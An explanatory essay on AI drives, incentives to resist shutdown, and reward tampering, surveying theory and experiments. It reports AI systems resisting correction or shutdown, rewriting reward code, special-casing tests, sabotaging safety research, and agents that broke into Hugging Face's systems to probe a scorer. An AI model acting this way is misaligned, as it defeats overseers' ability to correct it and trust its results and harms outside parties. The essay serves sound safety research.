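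### A reason to stay switched on

An agent that needs to remain in working order seems to have a reason to resist being switched off. Byrnes himself raises a version of this objection in a discussion under *Value loading in the human brain*. He is sceptical of giving a robot an intrinsic drive to recharge, because he doesn't want a powerful machine to have any basic motive besides the intended one, such as doing what its supervisor wants. The robot can still recharge as a means to that end.

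Whether a drive gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown depends on how the designer scores being off. Suppose the drive is the square of the energy deficit and rewards stop at shutdown. An agent with a deficit of 3 can earn 9 by eating at the next step and nothing if someone switches it off first, so it prefers to stay on. Once it has eaten, staying on brings a reward of −9 as its energy falls again, then a reward worth only 8.1 when it recovers, given a discount factor of 0.9. The total is −0.9, so the sated agent slightly prefers to be off. But if the designer treats shutdown as a kind of death and attaches a large penalty to it, the agent has a reason to resist even when sated.

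That penalty is hard to avoid in proposals for machines that protect themselves. A robot that is indifferent to whether it keeps working has little reason to avoid a cliff. Its designer would have to penalize falls heavily but shutdowns by its operator not at all, and the robot would have to learn the difference correctly.

Defenders of drives can correctly reply that leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, describes the common argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and protect its goal from alteration. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot avoids a flat battery for this kind of reason. But giving a robot a need to survive leaves those reasons in place and adds another that lasts after its task is done. A robot whose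 only goal is to deliver a parcel loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the parcel.

### What a drive leaves to learning

Even a permanent drive may not determine what a learner comes to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made this objection to Byrnes's reading of the salt experiment. Evolution selected rats only for how successfully they passed on their genes. The rats evolved complicated internal machinery, including a taste for salt when they need it, but no concept of passing on genes. Yudkowsky argued that people who see the salt-seeking as a simple goal that evolution installed directly underestimate this machinery because their own brains share it.

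Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky were drawing different comparisons. Yudkowsky compares evolution to the process that trains a neural network, so the rat's wants look like a poor copy of the training objective. Byrnes compares the genome to code that a programmer writes for the steering subsystem. That code runs throughout the animal's life, and salt-seeking in a salt-starved rat is roughly what it is set up to produce. The reply weakens the objection because it describes a way to keep correcting a learner instead of shaping it once and hoping the result holds.

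Choosing an agent's innate drives may not let a designer choose its final goals. Byrnes himself says that explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, arise from a complicated interaction between innate drives and what a person has learned. A hunger striker feels hunger but refuses food because of commitments that aren't specified by genes. If learned goals can override a drive as old and strong as hunger, they might also override an artificial drive against harming people. The wants Zador describes would then have a lasting influence on the larger system but wouldn't reliably control it.

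### Writing the code for kindness

Nobody knows how to write a drive for kindness. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants as one possibility, but adds that nobody knows how to implement it. A rat's tongue detects sodium, so evolution could create a drive for salt by attaching a reward to that signal. Kindness is harder because no sensor detects that someone is better off. Rewarding smiles or thanks would teach an agent to produce them, whether or not anyone was better off.

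One possible solution is to use concepts that a trained model already has. A reader suggested to Byrnes that developers start with a language model and build a steering subsystem that points to concepts inside it. Byrnes replied that he had a similar plan for what he calls "mediocre alignment". Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors show that researchers can find and amplify a model's patterns for some concepts, but strengthening "calm" also made Claude more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Strengthening a pattern for "kind" might have similar side effects.

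Another reply is that developers may already have a substitute. Current language models are mostly helpful, though nobody wrote them a drive to be helpful. When a reader raised this, Byrnes answered that it was irrelevant to the brain-like systems he has in mind, because they would work too differently. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues more generally that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If that is right, developers don't need to copy sympathy from the hypothalamus. But they would still have to know which inputs matter, and agents working for days on their own will meet situations that nobody tested.

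### Drives that permit cruelty

A social-instinct AGI that faithfully copied human motivation could also reproduce human brutality, with far more power than any one person. People have these instincts and still commit massacres. Byrnes's own list of them includes jealousy and the desire for status as well as sympathy and guilt, and loyalty can make someone kind to one group and brutal to another.

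Developers might be able to copy some human social drives and leave out others, keeping sympathy but not jealousy, for example. Byrnes thinks that each social drive varies in strength from person to person and can be so weak that it is effectively absent. But the drives may depend on one another. Shame at hurting a friend, for instance, may restrain people partly because they want to be respected, so removing that desire could weaken the restraint. Nobody has shown which combination of drives would produce reliable concern for others, and testing combinations on a very capable system would be dangerous.

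Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested a narrower model. A baby can strongly influence its far more intelligent and powerful mother because of her maternal instinct, and he hopes that people could influence advanced AI in a similar way. The essay in Asterisk calls this a wacky-sounding idea that Byrnes's framework could turn into a speculative research programme. However, maternal care is selective, and a mother may harm others to protect her young. It also differs from obedience. A mother who takes a knife from her baby because she cares about the child doesn't give it back when the baby screams.

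## 2011 to 2026: agents that tamper with their own reward signals

A drive can guide an agent only if its value tracks the actual state of the world. If a robot can lower its drive to charge without charging, the drive no longer protects the battery, even if nobody can alter the drive's formula. Olds and Milner gave their rats a shortcut of this kind, and an artificial agent might find one by itself.

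The reward channel is everything between the state of the world and the reward number that the learner receives. An agent that interferes with this channel instead of doing its task is *reward tampering*, or wireheading. Tampering is one form of reward hacking, but an agent can also hack its reward without touching the channel. For example, the can-collecting robot could drop a can and pick it up again to score twice, while its counter still works as built. Changing the total on the counter would be tampering.

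### An ideal agent with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. Their agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it, but researchers can use it to work out what maximising reward involves when intelligence is not the limit. Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the agent and its surroundings. The box passes each observation through a program that the agent writes.

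Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Programming the box to report 1 is worth at least P per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

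If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, the agent will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Higher rewards for honest work can delay tampering, but they rule it out only if honest work already yields the maximum reward.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether it has succeeded, so it makes the box show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that aims to predict its observations uses the box to make them monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it has written itself. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that for an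 agent with a reward signal, the box is precisely analogous to the rats' lever.

So far the agent risked nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In their simplest case, any alteration turns the agent into a simpleton that sets the box to report 0 forever. An intact agent can always give itself a reward of 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. It therefore does best by behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

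Man and Damasio wanted to build self-preservation into machines as a standing goal. In Ring and Orseau's argument, it follows from an unprotected reward channel, although nobody gave the agent a need. They present this as an argument about a special case, not a general theorem, and real agents have to learn what threatens them. Still, it weakens the idea that a powerful reward-maximiser without drives would be indifferent to its own survival.

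### Removing the reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. They distinguished tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with that program's input. For example, the can-collecting robot could edit the code that counts cans or tape a picture of cans to its camera.

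One of their examples is a small grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

reward = a × diamonds in the goal area + b × rocks in the goal area

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. At the start, the reward function rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects both values, and stepping on special tiles switches the sign of either one. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive makes both values 1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area it then earns 2, whereas under the correct function it could earn at most 1.

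Everitt and colleagues' main remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. The robot then gains nothing by editing its can counter, because its current function counts predicted cans and the edit would produce none. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions has a reason to avoid it, since those actions would be wrong by its current standard. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its current reward function would never change. This agent has no reason to resist correction, because it ignores the correction's effect when planning.

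They also describe an agent that treats the right reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent cannot gain by falsifying that evidence, just as a doctor cannot cure a patient by changing a test result.

| How the agent chooses | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both values 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
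| Uses its present function and foresees the effects of correction | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores the effects of correction | Neither avoids the user nor changes the values itself, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Each remedy has a drawback. The agent that ignores the effects of correction will also do nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage. The agent that seeks evidence may use bad means to get it, such as forcefully interrogating the user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention. It may also dismiss a genuine correction if its designer has misjudged how reliable the user is.

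To address input tampering, they take up Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. An agent with a good model of the world would take into account that it had added them, so its estimate of the number of real diamonds need not change. The remedy works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets observations that reveal how many diamonds there really are.

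The designs also rest on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. For instance, if other agents can inspect the agent's reward function, it may edit the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. The designs also do not help when the original reward function rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues analyse what an agent has reason to do, but a particular learning algorithm may lead it to do something else.

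### What an agent learns from reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that has to infer its goal from rewards faces a further ambiguity. If an office manager types 1 into a computer whenever a robot brings a can, and the computer passes the number on as reward, the robot can suppose that its goal is to bring cans or to have the number typed. Both hypotheses fit everything it has experienced. If it types the number itself and the reward arrives, the result favours the second hypothesis. No observation can refute that hypothesis, because the reward does depend on the number.

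Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of how it receives reward, given six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, and tests them when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended, and it loses little by testing whether that hypothesis is right. It can take some course of action that would secure the reward. Finally, it would be likely to win a contest with less capable opponents, here the people trying to stop it.

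According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and colleagues expect such an agent to outcompete people for resources such as energy. It would presumably do so for the same reason that the bounded agent seized its neighbour's store, to have a reserve. They discuss possible remedies, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, and describe their main concerns about each. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to the assumptions and argues that the overall risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is above 35%.

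Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejects the view of training behind many such arguments. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it, and it need not become the agent's aim. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has been computing things about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that a button delivers reward, but it can then also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that the rubbish would stay on the floor. If it aims to clear up rubbish, it therefore has a reason not to press the button. Certain algorithms have been proved to eventually find the most rewarding behaviour, but the proofs assume exhaustive exploration that a robot in the real world could not survive.

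Turner made this argument in 2022 about one family of learning algorithms. He has since conceded that reinforcement learning could strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward from the start, because the model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Offering a system that choice would be a good test because, like outcome devaluation, it separates two things that normally occur together.

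The two sides partly have different agents in mind. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that keeps working out what its reward depends on and plans accordingly, whereas Turner describes one whose aims are left over from past rewards. Their disagreement matters less if an agent can tamper with its reward from the start of training, before it has learned to do anything else, because reward would then directly strengthen the tampering. Both sides would expect trouble in that case. Two recent experiments tested agents in this position.

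### Language models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly have language models criticise or grade their own answers during training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, examined what happens when those grades are used as the reward.

They begin with a short proof that tampering is the best policy under three conditions. The agent can influence the measurement that determines its reward, it can do so at every step, and doing so always pays more than honest work. Let tampering pay 1, the maximum, and let honest work pay at most q, which is less than 1. An agent that always tampers collects

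1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever is best collects at most q + γ / (1 − γ). This is at least 1 − q less than it would collect by tampering immediately, so tampering yields more reward however much the agent discounts the future. With q = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, tampering immediately yields 10, while working honestly for one step first yields at most 9.8. The proof is sound, but the third condition already contains most of the conclusion. Designers can use the proof to see which conditions to break.

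For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by comparing their wording with that of reference summaries. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three arrangements:

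- In the control arrangement, the model gave only an answer, and its reward was the external score.
- In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade and was still the external score.
- In the self-grading arrangement, the grade was the reward.

The self-grading version of Llama soon earned a reward of about 0.95 for its summaries, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control arrangement, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The gap between grades and accuracy was widest for summaries, at about 0.92, and only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that tampering is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and honest success looks less certain. Mistral also inflated its grades but, unlike Llama, still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

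Under self-grading, a good summary earned no more reward than a bad one with the same grade, so nothing in the training rewarded accuracy. Llama's result therefore does not show that it chose easy reward over useful work. The models also did not need to discover the shortcut, since the experimenters had connected the grade to the reward, much as Olds and Milner had connected the lever to the electrode.

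The "honest" arrangement is more informative, because the models went through the same steps and only the connection to the reward was missing. The grades they gave their summaries still exceeded their scores by about 0.55. The connection therefore added about 0.37 to the gap. The rest was overconfidence that the reward had not caused, though some of the high grades may have been justified, because a good summary can get a low ROUGE score if it uses different words from the reference.

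Africa and Ting conclude that for models of this size, separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to tamper. They warn that this may not be enough for models that understand their situation better. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developer releases it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

### A need that the agent can reset

The self-grade was not tied to any need, and the model could award itself the maximum in every round. A drive limits how much an agent can gain, which is one reason Pihlakas and Pyykkö recommend bounded goals. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit protects an agent that can satisfy its needs by pressing a button.

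The agents acted in DoorKey, a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They saw only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of them. Reaching the goal earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, and faster solutions earned more. Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need was a number from 0 (satisfied) to 1 that started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for relief at each step was how much D fell.

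As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, rises and falls in the drive cancel out when there is no discounting, so the total reward from relief over an episode is the starting drive minus the final one. Since the drive starts at 0.75 and cannot fall below 0, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total, with or without discounting.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to 0. Using it at the start of an episode earns the agent the full 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive rises to 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 of reward as the drive rises, and a second reset only recovers that loss. Resetting repeatedly therefore earns no more than keeping the needs low.

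An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal earns most of that plus the reward for the task. Metoyer checked 200 random grid layouts at the two rates of need growth used in this test. On every layout, the best solution with one or two presses earned at least 1.46 after discounting, nearly twice the limit for an agent that never reaches the goal. A perfect planner would therefore tamper briefly and still reach the goal.

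The trained agents did not manage this. Each run lasted two million steps and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training. Half of the runs used normalisation, which rescales each batch of learning signals to a standard size.

| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
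|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All four settings | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second grid world, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, the figures were 0 of 20 with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

### Near-random agents with their needs met

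The failed agents chose almost at random among the seven available actions, unlike rats that keep pressing a lever. The entropy of their choices was typically 1.84 to 1.94, against a maximum of 1.946. A random agent would press the reset on 14% of its steps. These agents pressed it on about 6 to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27% when needs grew fast. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they wandered until time almost ran out. Even so, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum relief. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a safer claim than that it learned to tamper.

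Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so it keeps its needs low without learning anything. The relief reward can then teach it little except when to press, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare and obscured by the frequent relief rewards. The records are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 28,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had partly learned to reach it and then got worse.

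Part of the failure may simply come from lost guidance. Without the reset, the needs reward an agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps toward the goal. An agent whose needs are already near 0 gets almost no reward for either. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because with normalisation on, agents that had no needs and learned only from the task solved 11 of 20 runs, while agents with slowly growing needs that they could reset solved 1 of 20.

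### A price on the reset

Metoyer also charged agents for each press, in the setting with slow growth and normalisation.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect planner stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so the recovery came near or above the point where tampering stops being worthwhile. The total penalty for random behaviour may also matter. At 0.01 per press, a random agent's 91 presses total about 0.9, roughly as much as the goal is worth. At 0.1 they total about 9, far more than anything else in the episode, so an agent has a strong reason to learn early to leave the reset alone. Such a penalty is a practical remedy where the designer knows which action is tampering and can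 detect it, but it would not help against an unforeseen method.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of training, and 9 of the 23 failed. One was that agents would keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1 and solve about 3 of 20 runs, but they solved all 20. Another was that needs that keep growing would make agents learn faster by putting them under time pressure. Agents with slowly growing needs first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. The needs had helped by rewarding the key and the door once each. An ordinary bonus for each subgoal could do the same, so the result counts against this version of the competence claim.

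A prediction about reward hacking also failed. In DoorKey without the reset action, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve one need, while the other two stayed high. With normalisation on, 18 of 20 runs ended this way when needs grew by 1/30 per step, and none did at 1/160. Metoyer expected the same in the second grid world, but no run there ended that way. The agents that kept dropping the key lost more relief than they gained, so a bounded reward doesn't prevent a learner from settling into behaviour that scores badly on that same reward.

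The study is a single-author preprint. It covers two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with almost unchanged settings, and the agents could reach the reset at any moment. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which is a particular concern because the failed agents acted almost at random. The check that solving the task yields the most reward came after the experiments and assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. A programming fault also kept the needs from responding to doors during the first episode in each copy of the environment, with unknown effects on later learning. The difference between 2 and 71 solved runs is too large to be chance, but it is unknown whether it would hold with a different learner or a reset that was harder to reach.

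Everitt and colleagues' method would have given some reassurance here, since a capable maximiser has no reason to abandon this task, but the agents still failed. Showing that tampering brings little benefit therefore does not show that a learner that can easily tamper will do its job.

### Reward hacking in language models

Africa and Ting and Metoyer all made tampering possible in a single action. Denison and colleagues (2024) made the opportunity less obvious. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious shortcuts, from flattering the user to falsifying a checklist, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of trials, without any training on that last step. Turner counts the rarity as evidence for his view, but others can reply that the behaviour appeared even though nobody had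 rewarded it. The model is too old for us to infer much about current models from the exact rate.

Most reward hacking in language models does not tamper with the reward channel. A model asked to write a working program may instead write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Claude produced solutions of this kind to impossible programming tasks, and did so more often when Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector. The tests ran as designed but did not measure what their designers wanted.

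Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking found that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain why the misbehaviour spread. The instructions seem to have changed what the model learned about its own role from cheating. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on what the agent was computing when it received the reward.

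In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive appeared to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. This makes the incident relevant to reward tampering, but it is unclear why the agents wanted to understand the scorer. They may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they may have been trying to do the task and been unsure what counted as success. A choice between reward and a finished task could help distinguish these explanations, but the agents did not face one in this incident.

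### Whether internal signals are riskier

The Hugging Face agents had no artificial hunger, yet they targeted a scorer outside themselves, so making the reward signal external does not guarantee against tampering. Internal signals do not always lead to tampering either. Metoyer's agents did well with internal needs until they could reset them, and in Africa and Ting's experiment, the self-grade led to tampering only when it determined the reward. The common factor in both experiments was direct access to the signal.

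Internal signals may still be easier to tamper with in practice. Designers will usually want an agent to be able to change its internal variables, for instance by recharging or resting, so it may be hard to block a fake recharge without blocking a real one. Internal signals can also be harder for anyone else to check. A person can count the cans in a bin but has no independent way to measure a model's confidence in a single answer. An agent with a drive to keep its uncertainty low could satisfy that drive by overstating its confidence, which in Everitt and colleagues' terms is tampering with the input.

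A physical need has a safeguard that a purely numerical one lacks. If a robot fakes a full battery reading, its battery still runs down and the robot eventually stops. Metoyer's agents could move just as well with high needs as with low ones, so ignoring a need could never harm them. But the safeguard may work too late. A robot stranded with a flat battery has already failed at its task, and Routtenberg and Lindy's rats kept choosing brain stimulation while they starved.

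A drive limits the total reward an agent can collect, which is an advantage over an external reward that an agent can collect without end. Metoyer's perfect planner gains very little from the reset, whereas a planner that could award itself a point at every step would have no reason to do anything else. No experiment has yet compared internal and external signals fairly. Researchers would have to give two agents rewards that are the same size and equally easy to tamper with, one depending on the agent's own condition and the other on the task.

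Everitt and colleagues' remedies apply to drives as well. Suppose a robot's charge is 30%, its set point is 80% and its drive is the distance between them. If it judges plans by the predicted battery reading, faking a reading of 80% earns a reward of 50 and takes no time. If it judges them by its belief about the actual charge, faking the reading earns nothing and only a trip to the charger helps. For a simple robot, an engineer could write that belief into the program as an estimate of charge. In a large neural network, somebody would have to find where the belief is represented, then make sure that training did not change what that representation meant.
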